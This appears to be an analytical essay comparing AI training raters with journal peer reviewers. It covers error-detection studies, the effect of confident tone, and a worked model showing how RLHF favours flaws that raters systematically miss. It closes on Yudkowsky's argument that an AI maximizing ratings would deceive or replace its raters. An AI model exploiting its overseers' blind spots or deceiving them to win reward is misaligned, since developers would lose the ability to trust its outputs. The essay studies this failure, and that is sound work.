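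Advertised rates are also a poor guide to what people earn. The Pulitzer Center collected job postings from the platform Mindrift in 2025 and found no mention that workers might wait weeks or months for a task. Two thirds of the workers in the union's survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent of respondents received any pay for it. TIME described an earlier study of 250 workers on platforms that AI companies use, which put their earnings at $2.15 an hour after counting unpaid time.

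Detection probably depends more on what companies pay for than on how much they pay. A rater for the contractor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that he received five minutes' pay for a five-minute task even if it took him ten. At $14 an hour, which another Telus rater reported earning, spending ten minutes on such a task to check a doubtful claim would cut the rater's hourly pay to $7. A journal reviewer who spends another hour on a paper loses no income. Mindrift pays for each accurately completed task, which should discourage carelessness if the company can recognize an accurate rating.

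Higher pay can also improve error detection by attracting people with the right knowledge, and trials in journals offer some indirect support for this. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines two trials at a Spanish medical journal, in which adding a statistical reviewer raised the quality of the final manuscripts by a substantial 0.58 standard deviations, though the trials covered only 105 manuscripts. If specialist raters add as much, better-paid projects should have fewer undetected errors than a survey of $15-an-hour workers would suggest.

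### How many judgments each person makes

The average reviewer completes 4.73 reviews a year, according to Aczel and colleagues, although a few complete more than a thousand. The researchers in LeBlanc and colleagues' survey reported a median of six first reviews and three second looks a year, which took about 30 hours in total. The data workers in the union's survey had a median of 29 paid hours a week, about as long as those researchers spent on reviewing in a year.

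A rater who worked steadily on five-minute tasks would complete 348 of them in that week, reaching the reviewer's yearly total of nine in the first 45 minutes. A specialist with three and a half hours per task would complete about eight, which is still close to the reviewer's yearly total.

The number of ratings that go into one training run is much harder to find, because companies give projects code names and their contracts forbid workers to say whose model they are training. But it is possible to estimate a rough upper limit on one contractor's weekly output. GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters for Google in 2025, according to Fraizer. If all of them had spent 29 hours a week on five-minute tasks, they would have produced about 487,000 judgments a week.

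Aczel and colleagues estimate that journal reviewers worldwide wrote 21.8 million reviews in 2020, or about 419,000 a week. They assumed three reviews for each of the 4.7 million articles published and two for each of the 3.8 million that journals rejected after review. A single contractor could in principle make more judgments in a week than all these reviewers. The contractor's actual number must be smaller, since many tasks take longer and some aren't ratings. A particular training run would use only some of the ratings.

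This volume may make raters better or worse at finding errors. Repetition is tiring, and work often arrives at bad hours. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes a scene from Dzieza's article in which a batch of tasks arrives at seven in the evening. One worker asks how long it will last, another asks whether there will be time to sleep, and they exchange tips for staying awake. Reviewers can usually put a paper aside until they are rested, even if rising conference submissions are adding to their load.

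Practice might compensate, because a rater who judges hundreds of similar answers could learn which faults are common, but raters need to find out what they missed. A Telus worker said in the union's survey that the company scores raters every week on quality-control tasks, a regular check that journal reviewers rarely get. But other workers said that companies rejected their work without explanation, and only 14 percent of respondents found the standards for staying in the job completely clear. Respondents had also been with their current employer for a median of only one year.

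Reviewers have more choice than raters over which work they take on, and this probably matters more than the related difference in volume. The Austrian researchers received about 12 requests a year and wrote seven or eight reviews, so they could turn down papers outside their field. In the survey of data workers, 83 percent said they received tasks they lacked adequate training for at least once a month, and 20 percent said this happened several times a day. A rater who skips such a task may have no other work to do.

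Google used to encourage raters to skip specialized answers that they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who doesn't know the correct dose of a drug would then give a good rating to a clear, polite and well-organized answer that gets the dose wrong. Later answers with the same fault would also be rated well, so the errors would be systematic. This effect on accuracy is only plausible, since the survey did not measure it, but it would be surprising if raters caught as many errors in subjects they don't know as in those they do.

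### What happens after a miss

A flawed paper that gets past its reviewers can do harm, especially in medicine. If the fake migraine trial had been real, doctors might have prescribed a drug that did not help. But a published paper is public and has named authors. Readers can criticize it, other researchers can try to repeat the work, and the journal can correct or retract it.

Data companies also check their raters' work, but mostly before it reaches the model. In the projects that Dzieza describes, one group of workers writes rubrics, another grades the rubrics, and others use them to judge answers. Several layers of checking should catch more mistakes than one, as they do at journals. But the checkers don't always know more than the people they check. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that someone without that expertise had marked his answer down, and that managers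 told people to improve their averages instead of dealing with appeals. After training, a user can complain about a bad answer but can't see which ratings contributed to it.

A single wrong rating usually has little effect. Suppose ten raters compare the correct Python function with the shared-list version, and seven prefer the correct one. A reward model that fits those choices scores the correct function higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. If one of the seven mistakenly picks the shared-list version, the lead falls to about 0.41, and the correct function still scores higher. But if the shared-list version looks so tidy that six of the ten prefer it, it scores about 0.41 points higher, and training favors the faulty function.

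An isolated miss is therefore more serious in a journal, where it can put an error into print, while a miss shared among raters is more serious in training, because it can affect every answer of the same kind. Raters have no practical way to tell whether a miss is isolated or shared. They often don't know which company they are working for or what the model will do, so they can't take extra care with the answers that matter most. Journal reviewers at least know the subject and where the paper will appear.

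Raters, however, can face greater personal consequences for errors than reviewers do. A reviewer who misses an error usually faces no penalty. Some editors score reviews and may stop inviting people who do badly, but LeBlanc and colleagues point out that employers generally leave reviewing out of their performance metrics. Raters can lose their jobs. In the union's survey, 31 percent of workers had been suspended, 88 percent of them without pay. According to Fraizer, content moderators at GlobalLogic had to maintain 97 percent accuracy.

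A company can score a rater's accuracy only by comparing the rating with a reference answer or another person's opinion, so a 97 percent score means that the rater nearly always agreed with the company. If the reference answer is wrong, a rater who says so gets a lower score than one who misses the error. An accuracy target should reduce random mistakes on problems that the company already knows about, but it gives raters no reason to look for other problems and may discourage them from reporting any they find.

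Pressure can also lead people to cheat. The retail expert in 凤凰网's translation of Dzieza's article turned off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to change her requests so that they would fail. She then had another chatbot make the text sound more human. Data companies forbid this because they are selling human expertise. When workers do it anyway, the company may pay a specialist's rate for text that another model wrote, and errors that model tends to miss can end up in the training data.

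The closest experimental evidence on personal stakes comes from trials in which journals told reviewers their names would be disclosed. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines several of these trials. Named reviewers wrote slightly better reports, by 0.14 standard deviations, but their odds of recommending rejection were 44 percent lower. If half of anonymous reviewers would recommend rejecting a paper, about 36 percent of named reviewers would. The size of this effect varied a lot between trials, and a reviewer who fears offending a colleague is in a different position from a rater who fears suspension. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that making people answer for their judgments will make them stricter.

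## Experiments that tested raters on model outputs

The closest counterpart to the journal trials is a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, published when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4. They planted bugs in code ChatGPT had written and counted how many OpenAI's raters found.

### OpenAI's contractors and the planted bugs

The contractors came from the pool whose ratings trained ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Most of the answers they reviewed were no more than a few dozen lines of code, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each. To plant a bug, a contractor edited one of ChatGPT's answers and then described the flaw as if he had found it in a code review. The shared-list function is an example from the study. Contractors also had to test each bug on an AI critic, a model that writes reviews of code. If the critic caught the bug in all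 three attempts, the contractor had to make it subtler.

Other contractors then reviewed the altered code, as did ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code. Both models caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the people did. McAleese and colleagues published the rates as bars without numbers, but another of their charts shows rates of roughly 70 to 80 percent for the AI critics. The rule about the critic can't explain the models' lead, because it made the bugs harder for models in particular. The rule was also fairly weak, since a critic with an 80 percent chance of catching a bug has about a 50 percent chance of missing it at least once in three attempts.

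McAleese and colleagues blame the contractors' low scores mainly on how short their reviews were, then on their unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and then on how difficult the bugs were. The first reason resembles Greenhalgh's explanation of the *BMJ* results. ChatGPT's original code could also contain bugs, so a contractor might have reported one of those and stopped before reaching the planted one.

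The contractors' reviews contained far fewer trivial complaints and imaginary bugs than the models' reviews. Models that reported more imaginary bugs also tended to catch more real ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's reviews, the results were more thorough than reviews by contractors working alone and contained fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT's unedited reviews.

McAleese and colleagues also looked for missed errors by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". Most of this data was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person checked the answer using its critique, and in 24 percent of these cases the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater marked down a "flawless" answer as severely only 6 percent of the time.

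These percentages have different bases, because the 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If it flagged half of the "flawless" answers, the checkers confirmed serious problems in 12 percent of the full set. If it flagged a quarter, they confirmed serious problems in 6 percent, the same share that the second raters found without CriticGPT. A persuasive critique may also have led some checkers to see a problem that wasn't there. Even so, the second raters' 6 percent probably understates how many of the "flawless" answers were flawed, since those raters would have missed errors too.

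In a smaller experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming problem was correct, without running either. Tests had already shown which one was correct. The contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and AI critiques did not significantly help. Raters have a much easier job when they can run the code, which is one reason developers now leave much of the grading to programs.

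### Why two sets of bugs gave different results

McAleese and colleagues also tested reviewers on bugs that nobody had planted. These came from ChatGPT's ordinary training data, where a rater had given an answer a low score and pointed out a clear fault. Contractors wrote complete reviews more often for these natural bugs than for the planted ones. The planted bugs were more severe on average.

The natural bugs were easier to catch because a person had already found every one of them. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 obscure, and any rater has an 80 percent chance of catching each obvious error and a 10 percent chance of catching each obscure one. A first rater would catch 40 obvious errors and 5 obscure ones, for a true detection rate of 45 percent. A second rater would catch about 72 percent of those 45 errors, but only about 23 percent of the 55 that the first rater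 missed.

The planted bugs were selected in the opposite way, because contractors designed them to be hard to notice. McAleese and colleagues also call them "quite different" from the natural errors of language models. So we can't use either set to estimate what share of a model's ordinary errors its raters catch. Measuring that would require finding every error in a random sample of outputs, which people are bad at.

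### Errors in the text and errors that need checking

The medical journals mostly planted flaws in how a study was designed, analyzed or interpreted. If a paper describes a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, a reviewer who understands randomization can spot the flaw from the text alone. A subtle bug is also visible in the code, but the rater must work out what the code does or run it. A false statement may be impossible to detect from the text, since a sentence with the wrong date for a treaty reads just as well as one with the right date. An invented source also looks normal, but a single search will usually expose it. Expertise should therefore help most with design flaws, and time to look things up should help most with facts and sources.

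In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well people check facts when they can search the web. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and had careful raters establish which were accurate. Another 475 people, recruited online without any test of their fact-checking ability, then judged the sentences at about 25 an hour. They were right 75.1 percent of the time.

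Each sentence received five or six judgments on average, and taking the most common verdict raised accuracy only to 80.6 percent. If five people were each right 75 percent of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 90 percent of the time. The shortfall means that most people gave the same wrong answer on certain sentences. Some of those sentences may have been ambiguous, or the reference verdict may have been wrong. Either way, hiring more raters of the same kind would not have corrected those errors.

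An AI rater that searched the web for evidence was right 87.7 percent of the time. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, while the majority of human raters was right 71.3 percent of the time. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3 percent when people judged those sentences and the AI judged the rest, and to 91.3 percent when the people could see the evidence the AI had found. When they could also see the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. Jain and colleagues found that people improved with practice, and that eventually even the evidence no longer helped them.

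People also give factual errors too little weight when they score an answer as a whole. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of online workers marked ten kinds of error in model outputs while another group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5. Scores fell most when an answer refused a reasonable request, and much less when it contained factual errors or misread the user's text. Raters can notice a refusal at a glance but need effort to find a false claim.

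### Confident answers

Hosking and colleagues then tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people see in it. They gave the models a hidden instruction to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Online workers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out the models' refusals.

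| Tone the model was told to use | Answers with a factual error, according to workers | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers' judgments of error put the three styles in exactly the reverse of the correct order. Cautious answers had the fewest errors, perhaps because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the workers saw the most errors in them. The workers flagged more than half as many cautious answers as the researchers did, but only about a tenth as many authoritative ones.

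The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers checked no more than about 60 answers in each style and knew what they were testing. They also combined several workers' marks by majority, so an error that only one worker in four noticed would not have counted. The workers had little time, as they earned £0.60 per pair of answers at a median of over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair. Haste and the voting rule therefore explain some of the gap between the columns. But both applied to every style, so they can't easily explain why the gap was larger for more confident styles.

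*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) suggests that the problem extends beyond English speakers and the models of 2023. Tone can also affect a reward model. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small open reward model trained on a public set of human preferences. In 26 percent of pairs, the model gave the higher score to the answer that people had rejected, and rewriting answers in a more positive tone often made the mismatch worse.

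Raters who miss an error because it is stated confidently are making a systematic error. Journal reviewers in Emerson's experiment erred similarly, missing more errors when a treatment appeared to work. Tone is easier to change than a study's result, though, because a model can write any answer in a confident voice, while a scientist can't honestly turn a failed trial into a successful one.

### When raters disagree

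Counting missed errors makes sense only when people agree on what the errors are. McAleese and colleagues found that their contractors agreed much more about whether a critique caught a specific, known bug than about whether it was complete or whether it contained trivial complaints. Two contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they were judging critiques of ordinary low-rated code with no known bug.

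Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the human choices in Anthropic-HH, a widely used public preference dataset, with the scores of eight strong reward models. For about 26 percent of the pairs, at most three of the eight models agreed with the human choice, and for 7 percent none did. The researchers then had three new people review a sample of the pairs on which all eight models disagreed with the original rater. When most of them also rejected the original choice, the researchers attributed 64 percent of the cases to simple mislabeling. In one pair, a user said board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other activities, but the rater preferred the answer that suggested board games again.

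In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The team measured the reliability of the ratings with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when differences in the ratings reflect differences between the responses and near 0 when they don't. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the criteria, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses to messages about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage.

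The psychiatrists' disagreements followed a pattern. Their average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged in the conversation, and the third paid particular attention to culture. One could see a dangerous miss in a response that another considered good practice. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each outlook is. But if most of the disagreement comes from such differences in outlook, there is no agreed list of errors to compare a rater with, and averaging the three scores produces a compromise that none of them would recommend.

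How much raters agree depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 examples of emotional support from AI. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.80 on how well a response soothed the user, 0.69 on how well it reframed the problem and 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view. Endorsement matters for training because a model that learns from approval may learn to agree with people too readily.

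Averaging many experts' scores can produce a usable signal even when the experts barely agree with one another. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that the scores of 16 experts had an average pairwise correlation of only 0.158, while an AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the experts' average. Comparing these figures overstates the judge's advantage, because an average of 16 people is much less erratic than any one of them. By the usual formula for averaging equally reliable raters, a typical expert's scores would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, which is still only about half the judge's correlation. Agreement with the experts' average doesn't prove that the judge is right, though, because it may share mistakes that the experts have in common.

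### AI judges and planted errors

AI judges now do much of the grading in training, so how often they catch errors matters too. To measure this, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave the altered copies to twelve AI reviewers. Each copy contained four errors: one in a citation, one in the numbers, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle citation error might slightly change a figure quoted from another paper, while a blatant one might reverse that paper's conclusion.

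The share of errors found varied widely between models. When given a one-sentence instruction to write a referee's report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 percent of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 percent. With long, detailed instructions, they found 61.3, 53.3 and 37.3 percent respectively in astrophysics, and between 51 and 81 percent in machine learning. The next table shows the AI reviewers' average results by error severity, leaving out two small models that found almost nothing.

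| Type of error | Field | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Astrophysics | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Citations | Machine learning | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | Astrophysics | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Numbers | Machine learning | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | Astrophysics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
| Mathematics | Machine learning | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | Astrophysics | 54% | 41% | 69% |
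| General | Machine learning | 71% | 45% | 81% |

Blatant errors were easier to find than subtle ones in every row. The "general" rows dip in the middle because the subtle errors there were mostly typos and similar slips, which are easier to see than a mismatch between a paper's methods and its results.

In astrophysics, the AI reviewers missed three quarters of the citation errors even when these were blatant. A misreported citation, like a false statement in a chatbot's answer, often can't be recognized without opening the source. Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and download papers, never opened a cited paper. It also ran no calculations when given the short instruction, but with the long one it wrote 21 programs to check the papers' numbers and mathematics. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested their own system, Skepthical, which must read the cited papers. It found 46.7 percent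 of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7 percent. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned more of the literature.

An AI judge may therefore not check sources unless its developers require it to, just as a rater with five minutes may not search for them. Developers can change a judge's instructions more easily than a rater's working conditions, but a judge that still doesn't check will leave the sources in thousands of outputs unchecked.

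On clean copies of the papers, fewer than 10 percent of most systems' objections were clearly wrong. Objections to the mathematics were wrong much more often, 30 percent of the time in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. Other AI models judged which errors a review had found and which objections were wrong. One of the researchers checked 132 of the judgments about found errors, all on a single paper, and agreed with 127. The AI judges agreed closely with one another when they had a list of the planted errors, but much less when they had to decide whether a general objection was valid. Similarly, OpenAI's contractors agreed most when they knew which bug to look for.

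Some AI judges catch most planted errors, but weaker models can approve nearly everything. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested two older open models on 145 planted errors in conference papers. The models found 12.1 percent of the errors, or 22.2 percent when told to cross-check claims against the results. They gave similar scores to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected and those they had clearly accepted. When shown a paper's figures, the models gave higher scores and found fewer errors. Unlike some journal reviewers, the models were not swayed by prestigious affiliations.

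### Comparing raters with journal reviewers

The results for raters are hard to compare with those for the *BMJ* and *Annals* reviewers, who found between a quarter and a third of the major errors planted in manuscripts. The online workers in the tone experiment flagged about a fifth as many ordinary answers as the researchers did, but that figure is based on answers rather than errors. It also comes from a majority vote among people who had less than three minutes for two answers, while a reviewer in the *BMJ* training trial spent nearly two hours on a paper.

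The 75 percent accuracy in the fact-checking experiment includes correct verdicts on true sentences, so it isn't a detection rate either. A person who approved every sentence would score the percentage that were true. The task was also easier than a journal reviewer's in one respect, because each person was given one sentence to judge, whereas a reviewer must first work out which of a paper's hundreds of sentences to doubt.

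The planted bugs make a better comparison, but their designers wanted them to be hard to notice, and the journals' researchers did not require this of their errors. Missing one error also matters more in a function with one serious bug than in a paper with nine major errors, so at the same detection rate raters would accept more bad work than reviewers did.

No published experiment has given journal reviewers and AI raters the same material. The 2026 audit included no human reviewers, so it can't show whether AI judges now catch more errors in papers than scientists do. The OpenAI study rules out the simple explanation that raters miss errors because they lack experience or time. Its contractors were experienced programmers who had most of an hour to review a short piece of code, and they still found fewer planted bugs than AI models from 2024 did.

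## What a detection rate implies once outputs are optimized against the rater

A rater who misses 70 percent of flawed outputs can train a model that makes hardly any mistakes, or one that makes more than it did before training. The outcome depends on whether the misses are spread evenly over all flaws or concentrated on particular kinds, and we can't tell which from a detection rate.

### Random errors

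A grader's errors are random if the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the output is correct. Such a grader has the same false positive rate (FP) for every kind of wrong output and the same false negative rate (FN) for every kind of correct one. Suppose approval earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0. Wrong outputs then earn FP on average, and correct ones earn 1 − FN. If correctness is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both:

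expected reward = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × correctness

Gupta and Joshi use this formula for automatic graders, but it applies equally to people. The first term is the same for every output, so it cancels when the training algorithm compares each answer with the average for its group. The factor in parentheses remains. It is called Youden's index, or J, and it measures how much more reward a correct output gets than a wrong one. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one who flips a coin or approves everything. It is positive whenever the grader rejects a larger share of wrong outputs than of correct ones.

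*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how a model changes when it is trained with such a grader using group relative policy optimization. If J is positive, the share of wrong outputs shrinks toward zero. If J is zero, training has no direction, and if J is negative, wrong outputs take over. An imperfect grader with a positive J leads to the same end point as a perfect one, but more slowly, with a J of 0.5 requiring roughly twice as many steps. A rater who catches 30 percent of wrong outputs and never rejects a correct one has a J of 0.3, so by the same rule training would take a little over three times as long, but the final model would be no worse.

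This result has limits even when errors are random. If the model never produces a correct answer to some prompt, the grader has no correct answer to reward. The basic analysis also leaves out a penalty that most developers use to keep the model close to its starting point. Gupta and Joshi point out that with this penalty, training settles at a mixture of correct and wrong outputs whose proportions depend on J.

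### Two raters with the same detection rate

This hypothetical example uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Of a model's outputs, 60 percent are correct and 40 percent contain a single flaw that makes them wrong. Two raters each catch 30 percent of the flawed outputs, about the rate at which journal reviewers caught planted errors, and for now neither rejects a correct one. Rater A has a 30 percent chance of catching any given flaw. Rater B always catches certain kinds of flaw, which account for 30 percent of the flawed outputs, and never catches the others. For example, B might run every program but never look up a source.

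The two are identical as filters. Out of 100 outputs, each rejects 12 (on average, in A's case) and accepts 88, of which 28 are flawed. Filtering therefore lowers the share of flawed outputs from 40 percent to 31.8 percent.

To see what happens in training, we need to know how strongly rewards change the model. To discourage the model from exploiting errors in the reward, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers usually have the algorithm maximize this instead of the reward alone:

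average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the most popular choice in 2026 according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It is the logarithm of how many times more probable the trained model makes an output than the starting model did, averaged over the trained model's outputs. It is zero if the two models behave identically.

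The number β is the price of moving away from the starting model. At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one output to another gains nothing. This requires the reward minus β × log(new probability / starting probability) to be the same for every output, which rearranges to:

new probability is proportional to starting probability × e^(reward/β)

If one output scores 0.1 higher than another, optimization with β = 0.1 multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 2.7, while β = 1 multiplies it by only about 1.1. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a very large β leaves the model almost unchanged, while a β near zero concentrates it on the highest-scoring outputs that the starting model could already produce.

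If β is 0.1 and the model is trained on A's verdicts, correct outputs earn 1 and flawed ones earn 0.7 on average. The gap of 0.3 is three times β, so training multiplies the odds of a correct output by e³, or about 20. The odds start at 60 to 40 and end at about 1,205 to 40, which leaves 3.2 percent of outputs flawed.

Under B, the 60 correct outputs and the 28 with flaws that B never catches all get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0. The gap of 1 is ten times β, so training makes those 12 about 22,000 times less likely relative to the rest, and they practically disappear. The 28 and the 60 get the same reward, so the ratio between them doesn't change, and 31.8 percent of outputs are still flawed, the same share as when B was used as a filter.

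B's detection rate has fallen to about one flawed output in 50,000, because almost every remaining flaw is of a kind that B can't see. B is as careful as before and would still catch 30 percent of the flaws in the original outputs. A still catches 30 percent of the flaws in the new outputs.

The results are worse if the raters also make false rejections. If each rejects a tenth of the correct outputs at random, correct outputs earn 0.9 on average. Under A, flawed outputs still earn less than this, and training reduces them to 8.3 percent of the model's outputs. Under B, outputs with hidden flaws earn 1, so their odds relative to those of correct outputs rise by a factor of 2.7. The 28 outputs with hidden flaws are then weighted as about 76, against 60 for the correct ones, and 55.9 percent of the model's outputs are flawed. If β is 0.05, the factor is 7.4 and the flawed share is 77.5 percent.

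| Rater | Flawed after filtering | Flawed after training, β = 0.1 | Flawed after training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepts every correct output | 31.8% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| B, accepts every correct output | 31.8% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| A, rejects a tenth of correct outputs | 34.1% | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| B, rejects a tenth of correct outputs | 34.1% | 55.9% | 77.5% |

In the last two rows, both raters start with a positive J of 0.2, yet B makes the model worse. B's false positive rate rises from 0.7 to almost 1, and J falls to about −0.1. The theory of random errors doesn't apply to B because its false positive rate changes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors, whose rates stay constant during training, from systematic errors, whose rates can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid them.

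The bad result also requires B to sometimes reject correct outputs while always approving those with hidden flaws, as could happen if the flawed ones sound more confident. If B rejected a tenth of each kind at random, both kinds would again earn the same reward, and the share of flawed outputs would stay at 31.8 percent. If B always rejected the same tenth of correct outputs, such as those with unusual notation, the model would learn to avoid that notation, and the share of flawed outputs would settle at 34.1 percent.

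Real raters probably fall between A and B. Like the journal reviewers, they catch some kinds of flaw more often than others, but they seldom catch every flaw of one kind or miss every flaw of another. A third rater who catches half of the flaws 55 percent of the time and the other half 5 percent of the time also has an overall detection rate of 30 percent. With β at 0.1 and no false rejections, training against this rater leaves 16.9 percent of outputs flawed, and the detection rate falls to about 5 percent.

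Among raters who catch 30 percent of flaws and accept every correct output, A and B are the best and worst cases. Catching some kinds of flaw more often than others makes the rarely caught kinds more common by a larger amount than it makes the often caught kinds rarer, because those are already close to disappearing. Under these assumptions, we can infer from a 30 percent detection rate only that between 3.2 and 31.8 percent of outputs will be flawed after training. If the rater also rejects a tenth of correct outputs at random, the range is 8.3 to 55.9 percent.

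The example assumes that training reaches the best trade-off, that it can change the probability of each kind of output separately, and that the raters never learn from experience. A short training run would end closer to the starting point, and a rater who discovered the hidden flaws would no longer behave like B. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet extended Rad and colleagues' analysis to errors that a model can exploit, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and don't predict the results of any real training run.

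### Over-optimizing a proxy

A rater's approval is a *proxy*, a measure that developers hope will track the quality they care about. B's approval tracks quality at first. This table shows results for B, with the random false rejections, as β falls and training pushes harder toward reward.

| β | Outputs B approves | Outputs that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 82.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 88.6% | 37.4% |
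| 0.5 | 91.7% | 37.6% |
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 95.6% | 55.9% |
| 0.05 | 97.8% | 77.5% |

Gentle training helps because at first it mostly removes flaws that B can see. Once those are rare, the model can increase its reward further only by replacing correct outputs with ones whose flaws B can't see. Gao and colleagues observed the same pattern in training with learned reward models in 2022, and *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) also describes it. As the proxy reward increases, the true reward first rises and then falls.

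A developer who could measure true quality would stop optimizing when β is about 0.7, where the share of flawed outputs is lowest, at 37.2 percent. But a developer who sees only B's approval has no reason to stop there, because approval keeps rising. With a rater like this, it would be better to leave the model unchanged and discard whatever B rejects, since only 34.1 percent of the remaining outputs would be flawed.

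A cautious β doesn't help much if developers repeat training and measure distance from the latest model each time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, *k* such rounds are equivalent to one round with β divided by *k*. Two rounds at 0.1 would therefore leave 77.5 percent of B's outputs flawed, the same as one round at 0.05. In its experiments, the proxy reward followed this rule, but the true reward was significantly higher after repeated rounds than after a single round with a lower β. The formula describes where training ends up if it finds the best trade-off, but real algorithms may take a better or worse route.

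When graders give scores instead of verdicts, a simple model treats each score as true quality plus an error. Suppose quality and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. When a score is unusually high, on average half of the amount above the mean then comes from quality and half from error. Selecting for higher scores still improves the outputs, but their quality rises only half as fast as their scores.

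But the effect of selection depends on how quality and error are distributed. Errors might have a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve, as they are for wealth but not for height. If errors have a heavy tail and quality doesn't, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and selecting for them eventually brings no improvement. If quality has the heavier tail, selection can keep working no matter how strong it is. Commenters on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, argued over how much such theorems show. One objected that a misspecified score may have little to do with quality outside familiar cases, so the error is not independent of quality. A commenter who had helped prove the theorems agreed that independence was an extremely strong assumption and probably their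 biggest weakness. B's errors are not independent of quality, because B's mistaken approvals all go to flawed outputs.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists reasons to expect that AI far smarter than people would kill everyone. One is that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors".

He argues that the best possible predictor of human ratings must also predict the raters' mistakes, so it gives higher scores to outputs that cause raters to err. An AI that perfectly learned and maximized those scores would seek out such outputs, and he concludes that this would kill the raters. A neighboring item explains why the result could be so extreme. A reward from people doesn't reliably show whether an action was good, because an AI can also obtain it by deceiving, corrupting or replacing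 those people.

The first part of this argument holds in the two-rater example. Because B falsely rejects some correct outputs at random, a perfect predictor of B's verdicts would score outputs with hidden flaws at 1 and correct outputs at 0.9, and more ratings from B would only reinforce those scores. A cruder predictor that distinguished flawed outputs from correct ones, but not one kind of flaw from another, would score all flawed outputs at 0.7. Training on its scores would leave 8.3 percent of outputs flawed instead of 55.9 percent. So a reward model that predicts raters more accurately can produce a worse policy.

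Whether this leads to disaster is less clear. In the dialogue, Tyre asks why a reward that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be catastrophic, when it might only lose some value in some places. Wentworth answers that the reward would be fine if it were only slightly wrong everywhere, but he thinks human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations and that a powerful AI would reach those situations. Tyre gives an everyday example of a proxy going wrong. At 20, he tried to maximize the number of pages he read each day and predictably switched to lighter books.

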